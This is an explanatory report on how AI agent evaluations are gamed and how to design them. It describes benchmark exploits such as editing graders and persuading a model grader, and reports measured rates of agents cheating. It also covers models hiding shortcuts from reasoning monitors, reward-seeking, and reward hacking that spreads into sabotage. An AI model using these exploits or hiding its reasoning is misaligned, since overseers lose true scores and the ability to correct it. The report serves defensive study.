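### Near-perfect scores without solving a task

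End-to-end graders can accept a run in which the agent did none of the work. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, May 2026) tests how common this weakness is by using BenchJack, a tool that directs a coding agent to attack benchmarks. BenchJack first maps how a benchmark runs and grades its tasks. It then looks for known kinds of flaw, writes an exploit and runs it to see what score it earns. The exploit has to go through the benchmark's official entry point and use only information and actions available to a model under test.

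The team attacked ten benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro, Terminal-Bench and OSWorld. BenchJack achieved near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving a single task. On the tenth, AgentBench, which mixes several kinds of task, it could exploit fewer than 90%. It reported 219 distinct flaws, which fall into eight classes:

| Class of flaw | What is wrong | Example in a refund test |
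|---|---|---|
| Poor isolation | The agent and the grader share an environment | The agent can edit the program that checks the payment record |
| Answers within reach | The agent can find the reference solution | The list of correct refunds is in a folder the agent can read |
| Running the agent's output | The grader treats submitted text as code | The agent's reply can contain commands that the grader carries out |
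| A persuadable model grader | The grading model may follow instructions in the answer | The reply asks for a pass |
| Loose text matching | The grader looks for the expected words anywhere in the answer | A reply that lists many amounts passes because one of them is $60 |
| Gaps in the scoring logic | The grader skips a check or mishandles an error | A crash during the payment check doesn't count as a failure |
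| Reliance on the agent's evidence | The grader uses results that the agent could have written | The grader reads a status file that the agent can create |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has powers that the task doesn't require | The agent has administrator rights on the test server |

Most of the flaws affected either one task or every task in a benchmark. Poor isolation and reliance on evidence from the agent were the most common causes of near-perfect scores, because one such flaw usually exposes all the tasks. Checking tasks individually can miss these flaws. Gabor's *Every Benchmark is Broken* reports that tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 had received an average of about three hours of human review each, and that the developers had also tried an adversarial agent.

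Repairs often failed too. Wang and colleagues had a coding agent patch each benchmark, which stopped almost all of the original exploits. But BenchJack found new ones when it attacked the patched versions, and only four of the patches had cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half. On those four benchmarks, up to three rounds of attack and repair brought the share below 10%, and to zero on OSWorld and WebArena. The other benchmarks had deeper faults that a small patch can't fix, such as running the agent and the grader in the same process. A result of zero means only that BenchJack found no further exploits, and a more capable attacker might find some.

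*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) compares scores with and without a shortcut in five cases. The shortcut added between 0.447 and 1.00 to the score, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the most extreme case, from the WildClawBench benchmark, an empty submission earned full marks. The paper covers only cases with known shortcuts, so these figures are not typical of whole benchmarks.

### What agents do when a shortcut exists

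BenchJack was instructed to look for exploits, whereas an agent that is trying to do its task may never notice them. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes a Terminal-Bench 3 task in which the agent has to work out which billing records belong to the same customer. In one run, the agent did this from the records, but in another it copied the answers from a public code repository. Both runs passed, so researchers can't learn how often agents take such shortcuts without examining what the agents did.

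In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman searched old transcripts from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests AI models. They counted tasks that an agent had solved by cheating, for example by finding a walkthrough online or by crashing a server instead of exploiting the intended weakness. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) also counts failed attempts to cheat in its cyber tests. All five models tried to cheat in some runs, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rate for one of them.

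Other researchers built environments with known shortcuts, which makes cheating easier to detect. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models jobs such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up a program. The shortcuts were kinds found in public benchmarks, such as a file of precomputed answers next to the input data. A program checked the command log for signs that the agent had used a shortcut. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models play text games with planted shortcuts, such as a hidden file containing the solution. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave seven agents machine-learning tasks in which a shortcut raises the score on a public test but fails on a hidden one.

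| Study | What counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hamin and Edelman | Tasks solved by cheating | At least 0.1% to 4.8%, depending on the benchmark and the type of cheating |
| AISI | Runs with an attempt to cheat | 14.1% for GPT-5.4 |
| Thaman | Tasks in which the agent used a shortcut | 0% to 13.9%, depending on the model |
| Roth and colleagues | Series of three games with at least one hack | 17.2% on average |
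| Prasad and colleagues | Runs whose final solution relied on the shortcut | 57.1% on average |

These rates differ by a factor of several hundred, largely because the studies counted different things in different settings. Even within one study, a model's rate for one shortcut poorly predicts its rate for another. In Roth and colleagues' single-player games, GPT-5.4 never read the hidden solution, but it exploited a bug in the game's code in 28% of series.

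Agents also tend to take shortcuts more often when tasks are harder. Thaman made harder versions of each task, with more data and tighter limits but the same shortcuts. None of the 13 models took shortcuts less often on the harder versions. The rate rose from 11.8% to 19.6% for OpenAI's o3 and from 0% to 1.2% for Claude Opus 4.5, although the second increase is small enough to be chance. Shortcuts also became much more common when a chain of tasks reached its fifth step, the first that the agent could not check for itself. Roth and colleagues likewise found more hacking in harder games. A low rate on easy tasks is therefore weak evidence that an agent will avoid shortcuts on hard ones.

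Shortcut rates also differed between models that share a base model but were trained differently. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained mainly by reinforcement learning, used shortcuts in 13.9% of tasks, compared with 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3. All the models Thaman tested date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not apply to current ones.

### Reading the 57% and the 69%

BAITBENCH has three kinds of task. In the first, the agent predicts a value for, say, each customer, and the same customers appear in the training data and the public test. The agent can look up a customer's earlier values instead of finding a pattern that works for new customers. Agents' final solutions did this in 82.5% of runs. In the second, the public test contains near-copies of training examples, and agents relied on them in 72.5% of runs. In the third, the labels are coin flips, so an agent can beat 50% only by fitting its solution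 to the public answers. Agents did this in only 16.3% of runs.

Prasad and colleagues gave half of the runs an extra instruction that warned against such shortcuts. The warning lowered the average shortcut rate from 60.2% to 54.0%. Most of the effect came from GPT-5.4, which fell from 62.2% to 37.8%, while DeepSeek V4 Pro used shortcuts more often with the warning. In a smaller experiment, they asked agents to judge whether each attempt was valid as they logged it, and this made no visible difference.

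The 57.1% includes runs that are hard to call cheating. Without the warning, the instructions told agents to get the lowest possible error and not to use the test answers, but didn't ban looking up a customer's earlier values, which is reasonable if the same customers will return. The 54.0% is better evidence that agents break rules, because those agents had received an explicit warning. But it comes from three artificial tasks, each with a tempting shortcut, so it doesn't show how often agents cheat in ordinary work.

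BenchShield's headline figure is an even weaker guide to how often reward hacking occurs. Zheng and colleagues found it in 314 of 456 transcripts, or 69%, and say this confirms the scale of the problem. But they selected the 456 from more than 31,000 public runs, and the set includes exploits that testers had deliberately provoked. From SkillsBench, for example, they kept 55 of 23,648 runs, 48 of which contained reward hacking. Nobody labelled the other SkillsBench runs, so the true rate is unknown, but it would be 0.2% if none of them contained reward hacking.

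The collection is more useful for studying how exploits happen. Of the 314 transcripts, 80 contained more than one independent exploit. The first attempt typically came 60% of the way through a run, after the agent had done legitimate work, and the first success came at 76%. A reviewer who reads only the beginning and end of a transcript would therefore miss many exploits.

### Harness, compute and selective reporting

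Some developers have given their agents unfair advantages on Terminal-Bench. OpenBlock changed the time limits for its agent OB-1 in a submission to the first version of the benchmark, and later said it had not known this was against the rules. It then stored encrypted solutions inside the agent. The Terminal-Bench team removed the entry, and OpenBlock apologised publicly. QuantFlow's agent Pilot uploaded each task's test files during setup, which the company called an accident. The team removed that entry too, but invited QuantFlow to resubmit.

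A developer can also gain an advantage without breaking any rule. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) notes that leaderboards rank entries by model, while some developers leave the harness undisclosed or choose a different one for each entry to get the highest score. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. A company that compared a rival's result in the standard harness with its own in Claude Code could report a lead of 9.5 points, even if both used the same model.

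Leaderboards can also hide large differences in computing. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, Opus 4.5 scored 52.1% in a harness that used 256.9 million input tokens and 57.8% in another that used 3.9 million. A reader who saw only the scores could not know that the lower-scoring agent had used 65 times as many tokens. Buchanan and colleagues found that relaxing the time limits can also raise a score considerably, so OpenBlock's change could have had a large effect.

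Selective reporting is harder to document because unpublished runs leave no public record, but its potential effect can be estimated. If two equally good agents take ten independent benchmarks with no ties, each has about a 95% chance of leading on at least three, so its developer could publish three wins and leave out the rest. Publishing the best of several runs has a smaller but similar effect. In the repeated SWE-bench runs described earlier, an agent's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points.

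Sometimes the agent, not its developer, does the cheating. The developers of IQuest-Coder-V1 reported a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench, perhaps without noticing that the model had cheated. Wang and colleagues note that about a quarter of its correct answers came from copying the fix out of the project's version history.

When an agent cheats, somebody also has to decide how to count the run, and this can determine the result. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. It was measuring the model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. R&D World gives three results:

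| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | About 11.3 hours |
| Exclude | 71 hours, with a range of 13 to 11,400 |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours |

METR considered none of these figures a robust measure of the model's ability. A developer that published only the last figure could truthfully say the model had passed the graders. METR also disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post, because OpenAI had shared sensitive information. Such a condition gives a developer some influence over what an outside evaluator publishes, though METR's post still reported the cheating.

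### How well the defences work

Running the grader in a separate environment that the agent can't access is probably the most effective single measure. Zheng and colleagues estimated how many of the exploit routes in their collection each of six common safeguards would have closed. For four kinds of weakness, including exposed answers and grader files the agent can change, a separate environment would have protected 82% to 95% of the affected tasks. Blocking internet access alone would have closed only about 2% of the routes where it had any effect, because most of the exploits used files on the test computer.

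Safeguards of this kind don't help if the grader counts a crash as a pass or checks the wrong thing. In one Terminal-Bench 3 task, the grader ran separately and rebuilt the agent's mathematical proof from scratch. The agent still passed with an invalid proof, because its submission contained a setting that turned off part of the check.

Thaman reran the agents with stricter checks, protected grading files and less access to unrelated files. These protections cut the use of shortcuts from 6.5% to 0.8%. Task success hardly changed, at 83.2% before and 82.8% after, so the protections did not hinder honest work. Thaman expects the benefit to shrink as models find subtler exploits.

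Hidden tests catch solutions that fit only the visible cases. In BAITBENCH's classification task, accuracy typically fell by 25 points on the hidden test in runs that the judges labelled as reward hacking, and by half a point in the others. The judges could see both scores, which explains part of this difference. Hidden tests stop working if the agent finds them, as it did in the customer-matching task. They may also require something the instructions don't mention, as they often do in SWE-bench, so someone outside the development team should check them.

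An adversarial audit can find flaws before any agent takes the test, but it will miss some. On tasks with known exploits, BenchJack found the complete exploit route in 23% to 94% of cases, depending on the benchmark, while Zheng and colleagues' own scanner did so in 77% to 100%. The audits cost about $2 to $6 per task. The researchers turned off BenchJack's exploit-building stage for this comparison, so it may do better in normal use.

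Transcripts can reveal exploits that the audit missed, but reviewers need to read many of them when cheating is rare. If an agent cheats in 0.3% of runs, a reviewer who reads 100 transcripts has a 26% chance of seeing a case, and needs to read about 1,000 for a 95% chance. CAISI therefore recommends using AI models to help with the review. *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes giving reviewer models a list of the known ways to cheat on each benchmark, with examples, and a flag for other unintended solutions.

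Asking the agent whether it cheated is unreliable. In AISI's tests, models asked about their cheating described it as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often did not mention it. Even a full transcript can leave out what happened in the grader. Zheng and colleagues tested detection on tasks where it was hard to tell whether an agent had used a known weakness. A language model given only the transcript and the result was right 36% of the time. With records from the test system, such as which files reached the grader, their tool was right in 96% of the cases it decided but left one case in eight undecided.

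Most of these defences assume that the person running the test wants an honest score. To limit gaming by developers, the Terminal-Bench team required transcripts of every passing trial, began using a model to check them for reward hacking, and promised to publish that checker so developers could run it before submitting. Later, for the version 2.1 leaderboard, the team ran every entry itself, which also prevents developers from changing the time limits or submitting only their best run.

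| Test | Typical exploit | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Component test | Raising one measure at the expense of another | Measure both, and check the effect on complete tasks |
| Component test | Tuning to the same cases | Keep unseen cases for the final version |
| Gate | Refusing difficult but legitimate requests | Set a minimum for each kind of legitimate request |
| Gate | Submitting new versions until one passes | Record every attempt, use new cases and require more clean trials |
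| End-to-end benchmark | Changing what the grader reads, or finding the answers | Run the grader separately, hide the answers and audit before release |
| End-to-end benchmark | Satisfying a grader that checks the wrong thing | Review transcripts together with records from the test system |
| End-to-end benchmark | Choosing the best harness, budget or run to report | Let the organisers run every entry, and publish the harness, the cost and all results |

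## How do evaluations change what developers build?

A test affects an agent even when nobody tries to cheat, because developers use the results to decide what to change.

### Three routes from a test to an agent's behaviour

Evaluations change agents most quickly through the prompt and the harness. Engineers edit these, rerun the tests and keep the edits that raise the score. If a shop's tests fail every refund conversation that takes more than ten turns, an engineer will soon tell the agent to be brief, and it may stop asking questions that confused customers need.

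Tests also influence which model a company chooses. Anthropic describes how Qodo, a code-review company, was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5. Qodo's tests gave the model one attempt at each coding problem, so they missed its progress on longer tasks. Qodo changed its view after building new tests for agents. Within an AI company, test scores also guide research, because product teams can use them to tell researchers precisely what to improve.

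An ability that nobody tests is easy to overlook. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark for that ability didn't exist yet.

The third route is training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour in the high-scoring attempts more likely. These graders are often the same kinds of program or model that developers use in tests. Training reinforces whatever the grader accepts, including suspicious results that an engineer could have rejected.

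A rare shortcut can therefore spread. Suppose the refund agent's honest attempts pass 60% of the time during training, while a shortcut that it uses in 1% of attempts always passes. If each round of training makes an approach more common in proportion to its pass rate, the odds of the shortcut against honest work are

odds after n rounds = (1/99) × (1/0.6)^n

After 9 rounds the agent uses the shortcut in half of its attempts, and after 18 rounds in 99%. Real training is less regular, and developers can intervene. But the calculation shows why a rate of cheating that barely affects a benchmark score can be a serious problem when a similar grader supplies the reward.

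### Strong rewards and unmeasured work

Economists have studied this problem in employment. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmström and Milgrom (1991) asked how an employer should pay someone who has several tasks when the employer can measure only some of them. One of their examples is the proposal to tie teachers' pay to test scores, which could lead teachers to neglect pupils' curiosity and creative thinking.

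The shop's development team might have two tasks. It spends x₁ hours a week on the agent's completion rate, which the shop measures, and x₂ hours on protection against fraud, which the shop doesn't measure. If b₁ and b₂ are the rewards per hour for each task, and C is what the hours cost the team in effort, the team chooses its hours to maximise

b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ − C(x₁ + x₂)

An extra hour takes the same effort on either task, so the team puts all its hours into the task with the higher reward. With any bonus for completion and none for fraud protection, x₂ falls to zero. If neither task earns a bonus, the team has no reason to prefer one and will divide its week as the shop asks. This relies on Holmström and Milgrom's explicit assumption that people will do a certain amount of work without a bonus.

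To see what the shop loses, let the value of the agent be x₁ × x₂, so that it is worthless without both kinds of work:

| Pay | Hours on completion | Hours on fraud | Value to the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed salary | 20 | 20 | 400 |
| Bonus for completion, but the team still cares about fraud | 36 | 8 | 288 |
| Bonus for completion, and the team follows only the bonus | 44 | 0 | 0 |

With the bonus, the shop gets four more hours of work a week but a worse agent. Holmström and Milgrom conclude that when an employer can't measure an important task, it may be best to pay no bonus for the measurable one. The employer can also look for a way to measure the other task, or give the two tasks to different people so that a strong reward for one can't pull effort away from the other.

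This is a theoretical result about employees, and it depends on the tasks competing for the same hours. If work on one task also helps with the other, rewarding one can improve both. For example, a clearer policy handbook would help the refund agent complete legitimate refunds and recognise forbidden ones.

The theory probably applies to AI developers who have little time and are trying to climb a public ranking. It would predict that their models write code that passes a benchmark's tests but is hard to maintain. This fits the finding that maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written patches that pass on SWE-bench Verified. But models could write such code for other reasons, so the finding doesn't show that the benchmark caused the poor style.

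### Searching the web too often

The choice of test cases can also bias a model toward one behavior, so Anthropic tested web search in its chatbot with both questions that need a search and questions that don't.

Imagine two versions of the chatbot. One searches before every answer. The other searches for 95% of the questions that need it and for 10% of those that don't:

| Test | Always searches | Searches selectively |
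|---|---|---|
| 100 questions that need a search | 100% | 95% |
| 100 questions that need a search and 100 that don't | 50% | 92.5% |

Developers who had only the first test would choose the version that always searches, and would mistake each further step in that direction for progress. Users would wait longer for answers the model could have given without searching, and the company would pay for the extra searches.

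Adding the opposite cases is not enough if they are rare. With 95 questions that need a search and 5 that don't, an agent that always searches would again score 95%, slightly more than the selective version's 94.75%. It is safer to report the success rate for each kind of question separately, as the shop does for legitimate refunds and fraud attempts.

Anthropic found the right balance hard to reach and had to revise both the prompts and the test many times. It gives no figures and ran no controlled experiment, so this is an experienced developer's account of the problem and doesn't show how large the problem is.

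### Why guessing pays

Many benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this rewards guessing, because any answer that might be right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". For example, a model that doesn't know somebody's birthday has an expected score of 1/365 if it names a date at random and 0 if it admits that it doesn't know.

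The incentive changes if a wrong answer costs c points. The expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p)c

which is above zero only when p is greater than c/(1 + c). To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of t, the benchmark should set the penalty at t/(1 − t). The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to state the threshold in the instructions, so that a model knows how much certainty the task demands.

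"Why Language Models Hallucinate" (Kalai et al., 2025) reviews ten influential benchmarks and finds that nine give no credit for "I don't know". It proposes changing how these benchmarks are scored instead of adding a separate test for false statements, because a model that guesses less would still rank lower on the existing benchmarks.

OpenAI's summary of the paper compares two of its own models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions:

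| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Score with a 1-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 |

A ranking by correct answers puts o4-mini ahead by two points, although it was wrong nearly three times as often. The order reverses in the last column, which includes the penalty for a 50% threshold.

The argument about expected scores is mathematical and holds for any model optimised for such a score, but whether this scoring made real models guess more is an empirical question. Kalai and colleagues also give a cause unrelated to benchmarks. Before any reinforcement learning, a model learns to imitate text, and some facts, such as an obscure person's birthday, appear too rarely for it to learn them.

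Leading models still differ widely in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, calculates a "hallucination rate" on its AA-Omniscience test. This is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly, so a model can lower it by declining to answer. The firm reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026). It reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026).

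These figures don't show what caused the guessing. All three companies face much the same public benchmarks, so the benchmarks alone can't explain a range from 4% to 59%. The companies' own training and their decisions about how cautious a model should be may matter more. The low rates show that a leading model can decline to answer most of the questions it would otherwise get wrong.

A customer might ask the refund agent whether her money will arrive before Friday. If the shop's grader gives credit only for a correct date, the agent scores best by always naming one. If a false promise costs the shop three times as much as a correct answer is worth, the agent should name a date only when it is at least 75% sure, and otherwise say that it doesn't know.

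### A penalty that hid the shortcuts

Developers can also penalise the wrong thing. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally also covered the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

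Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) adds that features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common in the model's solutions over the same run. A developer who looked only at the reasoning would have concluded that reward hacking was declining when it was probably increasing.

The 61% refers to how often words related to hacking appeared, not to the number of shortcuts, so it makes the improvement look larger than it was. If shortcuts also became 26% more common, every 100 at the start would have become 126 by the end. The silent ones would have risen from 11 to 46, and the ones the model mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. The model used fewer words to mention its shortcuts, but it still mentioned many of them.

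In Google's similar run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking at a roughly constant rate throughout training, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. The evidence comes from one small run that was not part of any production model, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other models. The direction of the effect is less surprising, because Baker, Huizinga and colleagues had already found in an experiment at OpenAI that a model penalised for planning to cheat could learn to hide the plan and keep cheating (*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, 2025).

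Google gives the run as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Developers can still read the reasoning to find faults, as long as they don't use it to calculate the reward. The refund agent might write in its notes, "I haven't verified this customer, but the refund will close the case." If the shop lowers the agent's reward for such notes, the agent may stop writing them but still issue unverified refunds. The shop should instead penalise any payment made before a successful identity check.

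### Do models learn to please the grader?

A model could learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that, whatever the user or developer wants. This is more general than learning a single shortcut, and Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call it reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. As long as the grader rewards what the user wants, a reward-seeking model and a helpful one behave identically, so an ordinary test can't distinguish them.

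The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed what models believed about their graders. They made two copies of a model and trained each on artificial documents, such as news articles and textbooks, written as if certain facts were true. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred the opposite. In the other copy's documents, the preferences were reversed. The researchers then gave both copies the same tasks and calculated

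grader gap = share of outputs in a style when the grader prefers it − share when the grader prefers the opposite

A model that ignores its grader would have a gap of zero or less. Telling a model about the grader in the prompt would have been simpler, but models sometimes recognise such a prompt as a test and respond to being tested.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the grader more strongly. The gaps between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little, so the models had not just become more obedient to everyone.

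In another test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a restricted tool, and then finds that it can't complete the task without it. In one set of documents the grader rewarded completing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and in the other set it was the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
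|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version's honesty depended almost entirely on how the documents described the grader. Before it read any of them, it already broke the promise at a rate close to 87%, and documents about a grader that valued honesty stopped it from doing so.

To test the method, the researchers trained three versions of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, one to flatter the user, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to flatter. They also applied it to two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to reward-hack. With this training, the gap for gpt-oss-120b rose from 33 points to 86, while the gap for Kimi K2.5 changed far less. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive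 Beliefs*, the team's shorter account of the study, says the smaller change matches Redwood's view that Kimi K2.5 had taken up hacking only weakly.

In these experiments, the comparison between two copies is strong evidence that beliefs about a grader can change a model's behaviour. The evidence that reinforcement learning increases this tendency is weaker, because it comes mainly from one run of one model. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The result may depend on the model, the tasks or the amount of training. The o3 figures are for a version of the model that had less training than the one OpenAI released.

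### Theories of why variety might matter

In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij and colleagues propose a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning, and test it on several training set-ups. The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work in many environments, such as reward-seeking.

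If a model makes 10,000 attempts in a single environment, a habit that works only there can be practiced 10,000 times. If those attempts are spread evenly across 1,000 environments, a habit that works in only one of them can be practiced only 10 times, but a habit of working out what the grader checks could still be useful in all 10,000. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model, in which reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it is very rare at first, provided the training is varied enough.

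Both predictions remain theoretical for large commercial models. Doing what the user wants also works in many environments, provided the graders reward it, so variety alone doesn't determine whether a model learns to do that or to seek reward. The two strategies differ in tasks where the grader's score doesn't match what the user wants, such as those with a faulty test or an answer the model can access. A developer who repairs these graders removes some of the advantage of reward-seeking.

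### From cheating on tests to wider misbehaviour

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic studied whether learning to cheat on coding tasks affects how a model behaves elsewhere. They first trained a model on documents that described ways to cheat, then used reinforcement learning to train it on real coding tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew were vulnerable to those methods.

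The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point it began to misbehave in tests unrelated to the coding tasks. For example, when the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of runs. Further training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved in some agent tasks, which a test suite made up only of conversations would have missed.

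One remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It still cheated, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. MacDiarmid and colleagues think the instruction broke the link the model had learned between cheating and being a bad actor in general. If so, what a model learns from an action depends on how training presents the action, as well as on whether it is rewarded.

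This was also an experiment, but the researchers designed it to make cheating likely. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports a milder result. Its researchers trained Kimi K2.5 and gpt-oss-120b on a large and varied set of coding tasks with exploitable graders. Both models learned to cheat reliably, and the habit spread to some other tasks, such as a chess test against the program Stockfish. But they sometimes ignored shortcuts that were obvious to the researchers, and generally didn't try very hard to exploit a new environment. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they used different models and preparation. Together they suggest that a habit of cheating can spread beyond the training tasks, but that how far it spreads depends heavily on how the model learned it.

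Reward-seeking could also make later tests less informative, because a model that tries to work out what the grader wants may behave well only when it thinks it is being graded. OpenAI found that, by the end of one capabilities-focused training run, a model's reasoning about how others might be judging it had become so elaborate in some scenarios that researchers struggled to tell whether it believed it was in a test.

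### When a test directs effort well

A defender of testing could reply that all these cases involve bad or incomplete tests. Without tests, developers decide what to work on from complaints and impressions, which are also incomplete measures. On this view, tests are useful because developers respond to them.

Tests helped Anthropic focus its work on its browser agent, Claude for Chrome. The agent can read a web page as text or look at screenshots. Reading the text is fast, but a long page uses many tokens. Screenshots are slower but use fewer. Text is better for summarising a Wikipedia article, and screenshots are better for finding a laptop case on Amazon, where the page's text is very long. Anthropic wrote tests that checked whether the agent chose the right method for each task, and reports that the agent then completed browser tasks faster and more accurately.

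The test worked because an agent that always read the text would fail on Amazon, and one that always took screenshots would fail on Wikipedia. The complete task also required the skill being tested, so tuning the agent to the test improved the product. Anthropic gives no figures and is describing its own product, so the example is plausible but doesn't prove how much the test contributed.

Writing a test can improve an agent before anyone runs it. As Anthropic points out, two engineers can read the same specification and reach different conclusions about an unusual case. If the shop's developers have to write down the correct result for a customer who returns an exchanged pair of headphones after 40 days, they will discover that the refund policy doesn't address this case.

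Good graders can also help during training. OpenAI used reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios to reward traits such as truthfulness and openness about uncertainty, and reported improvements on a broad range of other tests. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced the main results on a small open-weight model, gpt-oss-20b. The model improved on subjects outside its training data and became less likely to behave badly when asked to play a hostile character. Results on other models were much weaker, perhaps because the synthetic training data was not good enough for them or because newer models had less room to improve.

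## How should the three kinds of test be combined?

Cheap tests can run after every change to an agent, while expensive ones make sense only before decisions important enough to justify the cost. The plan below applies this to the refund agent. It assumes that a component case costs 1 cent, a whole conversation with a simulated customer costs 50 cents, and the shop makes 100 changes and two releases a month.

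### A plan for the refund agent

| When | What runs | Cost each time | Cost per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| After every change | Code checks without a model, 100 refund decisions, 50 policy searches, 10 whole conversations | $6.50 | $650 |
| Every night | 200 whole conversations on a fixed set of tasks | $100 | $3,000 |
| Before a release | 400 tasks with both the old and the new version, 600 fraud attempts, 300 requests above the approval limit | $850 | $1,700 |

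A failed code check blocks the change, while a lower component score only requires the developer to read the newly failed cases before going ahead. Ten end-to-end conversations are too few to estimate a success rate, but they can expose a mismatch between parts, such as a payment tool that expects cents but receives dollars.

The nightly tests run even when nobody has changed the agent because, as Badagi and colleagues warn, a provider can update its model without notice. Using a well-chosen subset of tasks keeps these runs practical. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) studied a data-analysis agent at Meta whose full benchmark has 519 questions and takes about three hours. The study used old results to sort the questions by difficulty, divided them into 200 groups and kept the middle question of each. Scores estimated from these 200 questions differed from the full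 score by 1.4 points on average, compared with 1.8 for 200 random questions.

She and Lin advise developers to rerun the full benchmark periodically and to recalibrate the subset after major changes to the agent. They didn't measure how often the subset would miss a real decline, so the shop shouldn't base a release on the subset's results.

The shop releases a new version only if it meets three conditions:

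1. It makes no unauthorised refund in the fraud attempts or in the requests above the approval limit.
2. It reaches the minimum completion rate for each kind of legitimate request.
3. Its overall completion rate is no more than 5 points below the current version's, after allowing for chance.

With 400 tasks, the difference between the versions has a margin of error of about 3.5 points. If the new version scores 1 point higher, the true difference plausibly lies between −2.5 and +4.5 points, so the new version meets the third condition. If it scores 3 points lower, the range is −6.5 to +0.5, and the shop needs more tasks to decide. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) recommends "inconclusive" as a third verdict for such cases. A new version exactly as good as the old one would meet the condition at the first attempt about 80% of the time.

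### How many trials a comparison needs

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the size of such tests. If the two versions have true success rates p₁ and p₂ and work on separate tasks, each version needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

independent trials. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

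| True success rates | Trials per version | Cost for both versions |
|---|---|---|
| 80% and 90% | About 200 | $200 |
| 80% and 85% | About 900 | $900 |
| 80% and 82% | About 6,000 | $6,000 |

To tell an 80% success rate from 85%, the shop should therefore plan for about 1,000 trials per version, which leaves a small margin. Running that many for all 100 monthly changes would cost about $100,000, compared with $5,350 for the whole plan. It would also be too insensitive to detect the effect of most small edits, which may change the success rate by only a point or two.

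Testing both versions on the same tasks is cheaper. Tasks that both complete, or both fail, don't help to separate them, so the number needed depends on d, the share of tasks on which their results differ:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [d − (p₂ − p₁)²] / (p₂ − p₁)²

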